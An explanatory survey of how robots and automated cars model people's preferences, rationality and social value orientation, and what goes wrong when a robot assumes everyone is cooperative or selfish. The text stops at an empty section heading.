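# How robots learn and adapt to differing human preferences, and the risks of fixed assumptions about people

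## Robots, the people around them and the models they use

Human–robot interaction is the study of robots that act near people, with them or on their behalf. These include robot arms that hand people objects, delivery robots on pavements, and automated vehicles in ordinary traffic. Each has to predict what people will do and work out what they want, which varies from person to person. For example, a brisk ride that one passenger likes makes another feel ill, and some drivers let a merging car in while others close the gap. Engineers therefore give a robot a human model, a set of assumptions about how people's wants lead to their behaviour. The robot can use the model to predict what people will do from what they want, or to infer what they want from what they do.

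### Users and bystanders

A robot's user is the person whose preferences define its task. If the user likes coffee carried slowly and low over the table, the robot's task is to carry it that way. Engineers express this task as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) learns reward functions from people because writing them by hand is extremely hard for complex tasks and surroundings.

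A bystander, such as the driver in the next lane or a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot, has goals that the robot must take into account but does not serve. When an automated car infers that the next driver is in a hurry, it uses the inference to predict that no gap will open, and does not adopt the hurry as its own aim. Misreading a bystander also has different consequences from misreading a user. A robot that misreads its user does the wrong job, though it may do that job well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* that a vehicle that misjudges how aggressive other drivers are becomes unsafe or too cautious.

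Much of the research on robots in public places concerns bystanders, or "incidentally co-present persons", a term that *Walking with Robots* (2026) takes from earlier work. Most of them hardly interact with the robot. In the field study *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by walked past an urban robot without noticing it. But even incidental meetings change how people behave, according to earlier research reviewed in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024). In *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), some bystanders who were not the robot's intended users helped others make sense of what it was doing.

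Wang and colleagues adopt a test under which two road users interact if the possibility that both will want the same patch of road at the same time appears to influence how each behaves. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually don't interact in this sense, because the lights determine who goes. In a merge or an unprotected left turn they do, so a robot there needs to know something about the particular person.

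### Four ways in which people differ

People differ in their task preferences, such as how much speed they would give up for comfort. They also differ in how much they weigh other people's interests, which shows whenever helping someone takes their own time or money.

People also vary in skill and consistency. Bıyık notes that people may demonstrate a task to a robot worse than they would like because remote control is awkward, the robot has many joints to manage, and human attention is limited. Unsteady joystick control, for example, can look like a preference for winding paths.

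Some people readily adapt to whoever they are dealing with, and others do not. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* reviews psychology studies of tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Most people start to cooperate with a partner who plays it, but people who aim to come out ahead of the other person tend not to.

The same act can have different causes. A driver who fails to yield may be late, indifferent to others, inattentive, or confident that the robot will brake.

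### From wants to behaviour

In most of this research the reward function is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an outcome:

R(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + … + θₙfₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory (the whole course of a movement), each f is a feature, and the preference weights θ measure how much each feature matters to a given person. Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup by a short route, which takes 4 seconds and passes 20 centimetres from the user, or by a long one, which takes 6 seconds and passes 60 centimetres away. Ann's weights are −1 per second and +0.25 per 10 centimetres of clearance, so the short route scores −3.5 for her and the long one −4.5. Ben has the same weight for time but minds closeness more, at +0.75 per 10 centimetres of clearance, so his scores are −2.5 and −1.5. Ann therefore prefers the short route and Ben the long one, each by a margin of 1.

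People do not always pick their favourite. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′)), or P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a)) for short

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, meaning the total reward they can expect if they take it, and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions only the difference in value counts, and for a difference of 1 the model gives these figures:

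| β | Chance of choosing the better action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

At β = 1, Ann chooses the short route 73% of the time and the long one 27%. As β grows without limit, her chance of choosing the long route by mistake approaches zero.

The theoretical argument for this formula is that it assumes very little about the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts from a person who is content with a result that is good enough on average, and looks for the probability distribution over choices that meets this condition and assumes nothing else (the maximum-entropy distribution). This is the Boltzmann distribution, with one value of β for each size of shortfall from the best result. Negative values of β describe someone who favours the worse option. The argument is not evidence that people choose this way. *Boltzmann State-Dependent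 Rationality* (2024) calls the model natural but says its mismatch with actual human behaviour has held back human–robot collaboration. Even so, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model for learning rewards from human feedback, usually with β fixed.

There is a reason for fixing β. Double all of Ann's weights and halve β, and every probability stays the same, so her choices alone cannot separate strong preferences from steady choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the point formally: nobody can identify β without a calibration reward, that is, some task where the person's reward function is already known. Researchers who leave β out of the formula have in effect set it to 1. (Some robots treat β as a measure of confidence in their own human model, which is a different use of the same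 number.)

### From behaviour back to wants

To reason backwards the robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what the person may want, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the robot's belief before it sees the action, and P(a | θ) comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose a new user is equally likely to have Ann's weights or Ben's, and picks the long route. At β = 1, someone with Ben's weights picks it 73% of the time and someone with Ann's 27% of the time, so the robot's belief that the user has Ben's weights rises from 50% to 73%. A second long route raises it to 88% and a third to 95%.

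If the robot had assumed β = 3, a single choice would have raised its confidence to 95%. That is fine if the user really is that consistent, but otherwise it is reckless, because the robot would treat one slip of the hand as near proof. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that as the assumed β rises, the robot grows more confident and, when the person has chosen badly, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially. In the paper's simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

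Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. It often models whole trajectories rather than single choices, with P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)), and looks for the weights θ that make the observed trajectories probable. This is hard to compute because the probabilities have to sum to one over every path the person could have taken. IRL also relies on near-optimal demonstrations, which Bıyık says people rarely give. His thesis has people compare trajectories instead, which is easier for them, but each comparison yields less information than a demonstration.

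Both methods can learn only reward functions in the robot's hypothesis space, the set it is able to consider. Suppose the user picks the long route because the short one is noisy, but noise is not among the features. Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between Ann's weights and Ben's, and the robot will settle on Ben's. Researchers call this misspecification, meaning that the robot's human model cannot represent the actual person.

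### The weight a person gives to others

For encounters with bystanders one number has proved especially handy. Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle φ that states how a person weighs their own reward against another's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it from psychology into automated driving in 2019 with this formula:

g = cos(φ) r_self + sin(φ) r_other

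The person tries to maximise g. Suppose a driver can let a merging car in, losing 1 unit of reward while the other driver gains 2. The last column below gives the resulting change in g.

| Type | φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Aim | Value of letting the car in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | the other's reward | +2 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | the joint reward | +0.71 |
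| Individualistic (self-interested) | 0° | 1 | 0 | own reward | −1 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | the lead over the other | −2.12 |

The types are points on a continuous scale. In this example, anyone above about 27° lets the car in. If the other driver stood to gain 4 units, 14° would be enough, so a driver at 20° would let the car in then but not in the original example, without any change of character. The full scale is a circle. *Social Propensities* (MacCoun and Polcz, 2017) shows the remaining positions, with labels such as "martyr" and "sadistic", but work on driving leaves out the half where people want to harm themselves.

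MacCoun and Polcz also show why SVO changes predictions so much. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 each, two who defect get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the other gets nothing. A self-interested player defects whatever the other does. A prosocial player, who cares about the sum of both payoffs, is just as rational but does best by cooperating whatever the other does. If the other player cooperates, the sum is 16 for cooperating and 12 for defecting, and if the other defects, it is 12 for cooperating and 8 for defecting.

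A single angle can't distinguish prosocial people who want the largest total from those who want equal shares, because no weighted sum of two rewards can express a dislike of inequality itself. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) tested 79 consistently prosocial people for this difference and found that about half fell into each group.

### How laboratories measure it

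Psychologists measure SVO, usually with one of three tests, by having people divide points or money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The stranger cannot retaliate, so people have no reason to choose strategically.

The triple dominance measure has nine questions, each offering three ways to divide points between oneself and another person. Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997) give a typical question in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*: 480 points for you and 80 for the other, 540 and 280, or 480 and 480. The first option is competitive, because the chooser gives up 60 points to widen the lead. The second is individualistic and the third prosocial. Anyone who makes at least six choices of one kind gets that label, and the rest get none.

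*Modelling agent's preferences by its designer's social value orientation* (Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau, 2018) describes the ring measure as 24 choices between two splits, for instance 26 for me and 97 for the other person, or 38 for me and 92 for them. The researcher separately adds up what the person kept and what they gave, and the ratio of the two sums gives the angle.

Murphy and colleagues designed the slider measure to be finer. Each of its six main questions is a line of possible splits, and the person marks a favourite point. On one line you keep any amount x between 50 and 100 and the other person gets 150 − x. The score comes from the average amounts:

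SVO = arctan[(average to other − 50) / (average to self − 50)]

Scores above 22.45° count as prosocial (or altruistic, above 57.15°), scores between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and lower scores as competitive. These limits look odd because the six lines cover the ring unevenly. A perfect altruist scores about 61° on the slider and a perfect competitor about −16°, so a designer cannot copy a slider score directly into the driving formula.

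Murphy and colleagues ran a trial with 56 people, some of whom were paid according to their choices. Of those retested a week later, 89% fell into the same category on the slider, compared with 70% on the triple dominance measure and 68% on the ring measure.

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation (SVO) and cooperation, or 0.23 where participants were paid, so SVO accounts for about 9% and 5% of the variation in cooperation. Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010), in *Who volunteers in psychology experiments?*, describe SVO as a probability of approaching a new partner in a given way, which a strong situation can override. A robot would learn fairly little from a driver's questionnaire about how that driver will behave at the next merge, even if it could get one. It has to estimate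 the driver's SVO angle from how the driver moves.

### How common each type is

Published figures for how common each type is differ. Schwarting and colleagues summarise earlier studies as finding that about 50% of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic. Zuckerman and colleagues give 50% prosocial, 24% individualistic and 13% competitive. They attribute these figures to Murphy and colleagues, whose own participants had a different mix of types.

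| Source and group | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarting and colleagues, summary | ~50% | ~40% | not given |
| Zuckerman and colleagues, summary | 50% | 24% | 13% |
| Murphy and colleagues, average of three tests | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, triple dominance | 53.9% | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?*, slider | 55.8% | 41.6% | 2.7% |
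| Van Lange and colleagues, Dutch adults, 1997 | 71% | 21% | 7.5% |
| Van Lange and colleagues, psychology students, 2010 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Van Lange and colleagues, economics students, 2010 | 36% | 47% | 17% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the percentages are calculated. The 50–24–13 split is based on everyone, including the 13% who fitted no type. Excluding them raises the prosocial share to 57%, which matches the 57.4% that Eek and Gärling quote from a 2004 meta-analysis of people who received a label.

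The choice of test matters most when identifying competitors. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors?* compared two tests on the same 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. The triple dominance measure classified 913 people as competitors and the slider only 213, even though the slider classified everyone and the triple dominance measure left 1,349 people unclassified. Only two of the six slider questions distinguish competitors from individualists. On the other four, both types prefer the same point on the line.

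The share of people who test as prosocial also depends on who takes the test. Among Dutch adults, it rose from 56% of those under 30 to 82% of those aged 60 and over, and it was higher among women (76%) than among men (68%). Relying on volunteers also skews samples towards prosocial people. When Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet asked psychology students to sign up for future experiments, 93% of the prosocial students left their details, compared with 67% of the others.

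None of these groups is a sample of drivers at a particular junction or of pedestrians near a particular robot, so the shares are most useful as starting probabilities. Suppose an automated car's model includes only prosocial and self-interested drivers and assumes β = 1, and the car detects one driver letting a car in at the costs used above. Starting from Schwarting's 50 to 40, the probability that the driver is prosocial rises to 76%. Starting from the economics students' 36 to 47, it rises to 66%. After the driver has let a car in three times, the starting point hardly matters, as the two probabilities are 95% and 92%.

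### What is fixed and what is learned

Every robot has to make assumptions about people. In the simplest baseline that Schwarting and colleagues tested, each car planned as though the others were obstacles keeping to their lanes, which assumes that drivers don't react to each other. Treating people as purely self-interested is also an assumption. Murphy and colleagues note that pure self-interest is one particular social value orientation (SVO), the perfectly individualistic one.

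Designers can choose which parts of the human model to fix and which the robot should learn. A robot arm that learns its user's weights θ typically has a fixed list of features and a fixed β. Schwarting's team learned drivers' reward functions beforehand from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101, and their system then estimated the angle φ for each driver on the road. Both designs assume that people act to maximise some reward, with or without mistakes.

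Fixing part of the model reduces the data the robot needs, and without some fixed assumption the robot could not tell weights from β at all. But data can only correct the parts that the designer left open. If a car's hypothesis space contains no competitive drivers, the car has to interpret every gap that such a driver closes as haste or error, however many it sees.

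## What goes wrong when everyone is assumed cooperative or selfish

A designer can give every person the same social value orientation instead of having the robot estimate each stranger's. A robot that assumes everyone is prosocial moves ahead because it predicts that people will make room, while one that assumes everyone is self-interested waits because it predicts no help. Each assumption is right about some people, and the harm it causes depends on how often it is wrong and how serious the mistakes are.

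### A merge with two kinds of driver

Suppose an automated car wants to merge in front of a human driver. Waiting for a later gap carries a penalty of 3. Merging now carries no penalty if the driver yields and a penalty of 20 if not, because the car then has to brake hard or risk a crash. Half of all drivers are prosocial and yield 95% of the time, while the other half are self-interested and yield 20% of the time.

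The average penalty for going is 0.05 × 20 = 1 with a prosocial driver and 0.8 × 20 = 16 with a self-interested one. A car that assumes everyone is cooperative always goes and incurs an average penalty of 8.5, while a car that assumes everyone is selfish always waits and incurs a penalty of 3. If the car knew each driver's type, it would go in front of the prosocial drivers and wait for the others, with an average penalty of 2.

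Assuming selfishness is no longer the better choice if the lane is about to end and the penalty for waiting rises to 12. Always going, which assumes cooperation, still has a penalty of 8.5, and knowing the driver's type lowers the penalty to 6.5.

| Cost of waiting | Always go | Always wait | Know the type | Saved by knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
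| 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 20 | 8.5 | 0 |

The last column compares knowing the type with following the better of the two fixed rules. Knowing the type doesn't help if the penalty for waiting is less than 1 or more than 16, because the car would then treat both types alike.

The penalty for waiting matters more here than the mix of drivers. If a share s of drivers is prosocial, always going has an average penalty of 16 − 15s. Going is therefore better than waiting only if more than 87% of drivers are prosocial when the penalty for waiting is 3, or more than 27% when it is 12. Psychologists have published prosocial shares ranging from 36% among Dutch economics students to 71% among Dutch adults. Anywhere in that range, the car should wait when the penalty for waiting is 3 and go when it is 12.

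The 95% and the 20% are fixed in the example, but in real traffic people's willingness to yield depends on what they expect the robot to do.

### Robots that expect no help

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in robots crossing crowds. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a way through usually exists.

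Poor prediction is an obvious possible cause of a robot freezing in a crowd. If a robot forecasts each pedestrian separately, its uncertainty grows the further ahead it looks, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor. Other researchers had therefore worked on more accurate forecasts. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that these can't fully solve the problem, because a robot may freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. For example, if a row of people walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder and it takes their paths as given, it has to go round them all, even when they would gladly have let it through. Such a robot assumes that people don't react to it at all, which isn't strictly the same as assuming they are selfish, but in both cases it counts on nobody making room.

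Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the people and the robot together and allows for everyone giving way a little. A trial in a university cafeteria at peak hours tested several planners, including this one, over 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of Trautman's planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, because highly evasive paths carry dangers of their own. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

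### Robots that always yield

Waiting causes another problem, but only once people learn to expect it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse how pedestrians will behave around automated cars. It models their encounters as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. According to Millard-Ball's summary for Planetizen, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians today invariably yield on most streets, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose than the driver, who may be drunk or looking elsewhere.

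To illustrate how strong this effect is, suppose waiting delays a pedestrian by 10 seconds and being hit is as bad as losing 10 million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. Few pedestrians would trust an unknown driver that much, but they might trust a car that brakes for everyone when it has room.

According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball concludes from the model that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity, which may encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. Millard-Ball also concludes that automated cars will be at a strategic disadvantage that slows them down in city traffic and may hold back their adoption. Researchers often call this exploitation, which prejudges some cases. For example, a pedestrian who steps onto a crosswalk without fear is using a right of way they already have by law.

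Data from real roads partly fit the prediction. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured how closely human drivers cut in ahead of Waymo robotaxis. The median gap was 7.58 metres in 706 such cut-ins, against 9.57 metres in 3,172 cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The difference hardly shrank when they compared cars at similar speeds (7.51 and 9.25 metres). However, 9.1% of the gaps ahead of a Waymo were under 5 metres, against 14.4% of those ahead of human-driven cars.

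Some drivers may be taking advantage of a car that will let them in. Others may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and reliably, which makes a shorter gap a reasonable choice. Alhuraish and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations from trajectories alone, and they add that Waymos leave more room ahead, which could also affect which gaps drivers accept. Most of these cut-ins were less alarming than the distances suggest. In 91% of those ahead of a Waymo, the two cars were not closing on each other at the moment of entry.

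If the problem is that a vehicle is certain to yield, a small chance of not yielding might solve it. Soni and Fox (2026) tested this in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, using a model called Sequential Chicken. The model divides the approach into short turns, and on each turn the pedestrian and the vehicle choose at the same moment to go fast or slow. Slowing down loses time, but if they arrive together, both receive a collision penalty. The best strategy for either is partly random, with a chance of yielding that rises as the two get closer but never becomes certain.

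In a simplified version with a single turn, suppose the pedestrian loses 1 second by slowing down and the equivalent of 100 seconds in a collision. The pedestrian does better by pressing on only if the vehicle presses on less than 1% of the time, so a vehicle that presses on slightly more often gives the pedestrian a reason to slow down.

In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle. The pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of the 572 recorded moments when the two were on course to meet. Pedestrians yielded more as the distance shrank, much as the model predicts. But a collision penalty of only 3 seconds fitted their behaviour best, while the vehicle's software used 100. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an uncomfortable near miss as much as a collision. If so, a robot could discourage people from pushing in front of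 it without endangering anyone.

The setting was also very artificial. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take small steps, and they knew that a passenger on board could stop it. The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved later said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three stops are very little data, but they are direct evidence that a guaranteed stop can encourage people to act more aggressively.

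Waymo has meanwhile moved away from extreme caution on public roads. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes a senior product director at the company, Chris Ludwick, who says it has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, Ludwick says, and the change was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. One pedestrian described a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. (The cut-in data come from a collection that researchers first described in 2021, so they may say little about how people treat the newer style.)

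A more assertive car has to rely on its predictions of who will hold back. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes how a journalist, Fowler, recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop at a crosswalk in one week. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler would step out and then pause to see whether the car would stop, which could easily look like a decision to let the car pass. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. These reports establish that such encounters happen, but don't give a rate to compare with human drivers'.

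### Robots that expect people to make room

Trautman's results supported assuming cooperation. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested that assumption in a much tighter space, measuring 3.5 by 3.5 metres. Two participants at a time walked back and forth to build towers from coloured blocks while a robot crossed the same floor between workstations. The final data cover 80 people, 40 at the University of Michigan and 40 at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse.

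Every pair completed five trials of about three and a half minutes each. The robot's planner stayed the same, and only its way of predicting people changed. The error in this table is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds.

| Predictor | What it assumes about people | Error, Michigan | Error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing; the robot ignores them | – | – |
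| Static | they stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | they keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | they move like people in recorded crowds | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | they share the work of avoiding collisions | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Stratton and colleagues count CoHAN and the Human Scene Transformer as cooperation-based, the latter because it learned from recordings of pedestrians who avoid one another. They expected these two predictors to do best but found no definitive gain. On team productivity, which averages how fast the people and the robot reached their goals, CoHAN beat only the static predictor, and both cooperation-based predictors scored lower than the robot that ignored people. People also took less direct paths around CoHAN than around any other version, and reported more frustration with it than with the static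 predictor. The Human Scene Transformer did better on comfort. People moved more smoothly around it than around the static and constant-velocity versions, and felt less discomfort with it than with the robot that ignored them.

The productivity result is a weaker argument for ignoring people than it may seem, because half of the team score comes from the robot's own goals, which it reaches quickly when it doesn't give way. In Toulouse, faster and more direct robot motion was associated with more discomfort.

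To find out why cooperation-based prediction helped so little, the researchers computed a measure called responsibility, the share that one party takes in resolving a coming collision. It is positive if someone moves to avoid the collision, negative if they move towards a more direct collision, and zero if they change nothing or no collision is coming.

| Site and robot | People towards the robot | Robot towards people |
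|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Stretch (24.5 kg) | −0.041 | 0.032 |
| Toulouse, PR2 (226.8 kg) | 0.024 | 0.183 |

In both Toulouse and Michigan, people did less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them, and in Michigan their average contribution to avoidance was negative. CoHAN assumes that people and robots contribute equally, and its predictions were much worse in Michigan than in Toulouse.

The robot's size may explain the difference between the sites. People in Michigan often ignored the small Stretch and reached around it to place a block. Sometimes the robot then got stuck near its goal and kept blocking the person's way. The PR2 is twice as wide and nine times as heavy, so people may have been more willing to let it pass. *Walking with Robots* cites an experiment in which size and movement also affected how people walked around two robots, a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning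 robot. But the two groups in Stratton's study also differed in country and age, and the researchers say they cannot separate the causes.

The task may also have lowered cooperation. Participants had towers to finish and believed the robot was only monitoring their progress, so they had little reason to step aside. The robot also moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so they had little to fear from a collision. The cafeteria and the block-building task can each be informative about their own setting, but a designer would need to know which one a new workplace resembles.

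### Robots that expect people to follow their lead

Some robots assume cooperation less openly. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, wanted a car that takes account of its own effect on other drivers. The car first learns a typical driver's reward function R_H by inverse reinforcement learning. For each plan u_R that it might carry out, it then works out the driver's best response:

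u_H*(u_R) = the driver's action u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

Finally, the robot chooses the plan that maximizes its own reward function, R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). Game theorists call this a Stackelberg or leader–follower game, in which the leader commits first and the follower adapts.

This calculation produces useful behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed. The car merges ahead of a human driver because it predicts that the driver will slow down, whereas a car that treats people as moving obstacles merges behind. It also backs up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. In a user study, people responded as intended. A later book chapter, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, defends the method as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

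Followers in this sense can be selfish. In the merge example, once the car has committed to the gap, the driver loses a little time by yielding but far more by crashing, so even a purely self-interested driver yields. The model therefore predicts that everyone will yield, whereas in the example 95% of one type and 20% of the other did. Real drivers may fail to yield because they haven't noticed what the car is about to do or because they expect it to back down.

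In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object to modeling the human driver as a pure follower, who takes the car's future path as settled and never tries to influence it. Such a driver must also be able to see or predict that path exactly, which is realistic only for very short periods. In their planner, the driver reacts to what the car is doing now, in half-second steps, with the random errors of the Boltzmann-rational model. The driver still moves second within each step but doesn't need to know the whole plan.

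They then simulated a difficult merge in which the car starts behind the human driver. Their planner overtook first and then merged. When they added the calculation that Sadigh's team uses to exploit the driver's response, the car cut in before it had finished overtaking and caused a collision. In another test, the planner assumed the driver knew the car's path, but the simulated driver held a constant slow speed. At every step the planner predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible, and the car eventually had to brake abruptly. These tests used simulated drivers and two vehicles, and Fisac and colleagues note that the added calculation made no difference in some other situations.

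Engineers still fix the roles of leader and follower in advance. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a leader–follower controller takes an input of 0 or 1 that decides which vehicle leads. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that suits the leader best. Game theorists often use this rule for mathematical convenience, but on a road it assumes a small courtesy from the other driver.

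### Robots that assume one attitude to risk

Most of these models also assume people are risk-neutral, meaning that they weigh each outcome only by its probability. The usual Boltzmann-rational model does too, because it uses expected reward. But people who care equally little about the robot can still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking.

In the merge, the human driver loses 3 by yielding and 20 if neither side gives way. If the driver sees a 20% chance that the car will hold its course, closing the gap has an expected loss of 4, so a risk-neutral driver yields. A bolder driver who sees the same chance but counts the loss of 20 as only 10 expects to lose 2, and closes the gap. A car that assumes risk neutrality expects both kinds of driver to yield, so it goes. If a quarter of drivers are bold, the car loses 5 on average by going, when it would have lost 3 by waiting.

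Assuming that every driver is risk-neutral can also make the car wait needlessly. If drivers see only a 10% chance that the car will hold its course, a risk-neutral driver expects a penalty of 2 for closing the gap, which is too low to make them yield, so the car waits. But a cautious driver who counts the bad outcome double expects a penalty of 4 and would yield. If half of all drivers are cautious, a car able to recognise them would reduce its own average penalty from 3 to 1.5.

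All of these drivers are self-interested, but the bold one looks competitive and the cautious one looks prosocial. A robot that assumes a fixed attitude to risk for everyone may therefore misread their social value orientation.

Real drivers react in opposite ways to the same vehicles. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports how 13 participants said they had responded to automated vehicles, which some of them found aggressive or reckless. Five said they took the initiative, and seven said they became more conservative. A robot that assumed either reaction for everyone would have been wrong about at least five of them. These are self-reports, and they don't show whether attitude to risk was the reason.

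### Whether cooperation extends to robots

Psychologists measure social value orientation between people, and someone who is generous to strangers may not be generous to a machine. This difference could change how someone plays MacCoun and Polcz's prisoner's dilemma, in which players get 8 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the other gets 0. Let w be the weight a player puts on the partner's points, relative to their own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 8 + 8w > 12. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 12w > 4 + 4w. Both conditions simplify to w > 0.5. So a player who values a human partner's points as much as their own will cooperate with people, but will defect against a robot if they value its points less than half as much as their own.

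In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Most tests of social value orientation work the same way. Playing the game with a robot as the recipient would measure w fairly directly, but a robot has no use for money, so it is less clear what the player is being generous to. In traffic, the interests at stake are usually a passenger's, and a driver might reasonably treat an empty robotaxi differently from a full one.

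The robot's own strategy also affects whether people cooperate. Over ten rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a robot that always cooperates earns 120 points by always defecting and 80 by always cooperating. If the robot plays tit-for-tat, constant defection earns only 48 while cooperation still earns 80, so even a self-interested person does better by cooperating. A driver rarely meets the same automated car twice, but cars in one fleet tend to run the same software, so what the driver learns from one will often hold for the rest.

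Evidence from shared spaces suggests that people cooperate less with robots, but it does not isolate w. People could be leaving shorter gaps ahead of a Waymo because they trust its brakes. Stratton and colleagues read their results as consistent with earlier findings that people often apply different social norms to robots. But their responsibility scores compare what people did for the robot with what the robot did for people. To test whether people cooperate less with robots than with each other, a study would need to make the same comparison between two people in the same room.

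### The case for a fixed assumption

A fixed assumption has practical advantages. An engineer can predict what a car that always waits will do and test it on a track. Estimating each driver's character adds another component that may fail, perhaps only with kinds of drivers that nobody tested.

Simple models of people can also be hard to beat. The most accurate predictor at both of Stratton's sites was a constant-velocity model, which does not represent cooperation or selfishness. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) concede in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that treating other cars as moving obstacles is physically safe, but they object that the resulting behaviour is defensive and hard for others to read.

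When one mistake is much worse than the other, it makes sense to risk the milder one. In the original merge, the penalty for waiting for a prosocial driver is 2 higher than for going, while the penalty for going in front of a self-interested driver is 13 higher than for waiting. If the car acts on a guess about each driver's type and is right 80% of the time with both types, its average penalty is 3.5, which is worse than always waiting. Its guesses must be right more than 87% of the time to do better than always waiting. When the penalty for waiting is 12, the two mistakes are closer in severity, and 73% accuracy is enough to do better than always going.

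Safety records give the cautious approach some support. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Other vehicles also ran into the back of them 40% less often, which is evidence against the worry that careful cars just cause other people to crash. But these cars never drive drunk or drowsy, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the benefit comes from their assumptions about people. The figures also cover only crashes, which leaves out most of the delay a car causes by waiting too long.

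## Estimating how much weight a person gives to others

In the merge example, knowing whether a driver was prosocial or self-interested lowered the car's average penalty by up to 3.75. To get that benefit, the car has to estimate the driver's social value orientation (SVO) from a few seconds of movement. Schwarting and colleagues introduced a method for this, and later systems have used parts of it.

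### From a movement to an angle

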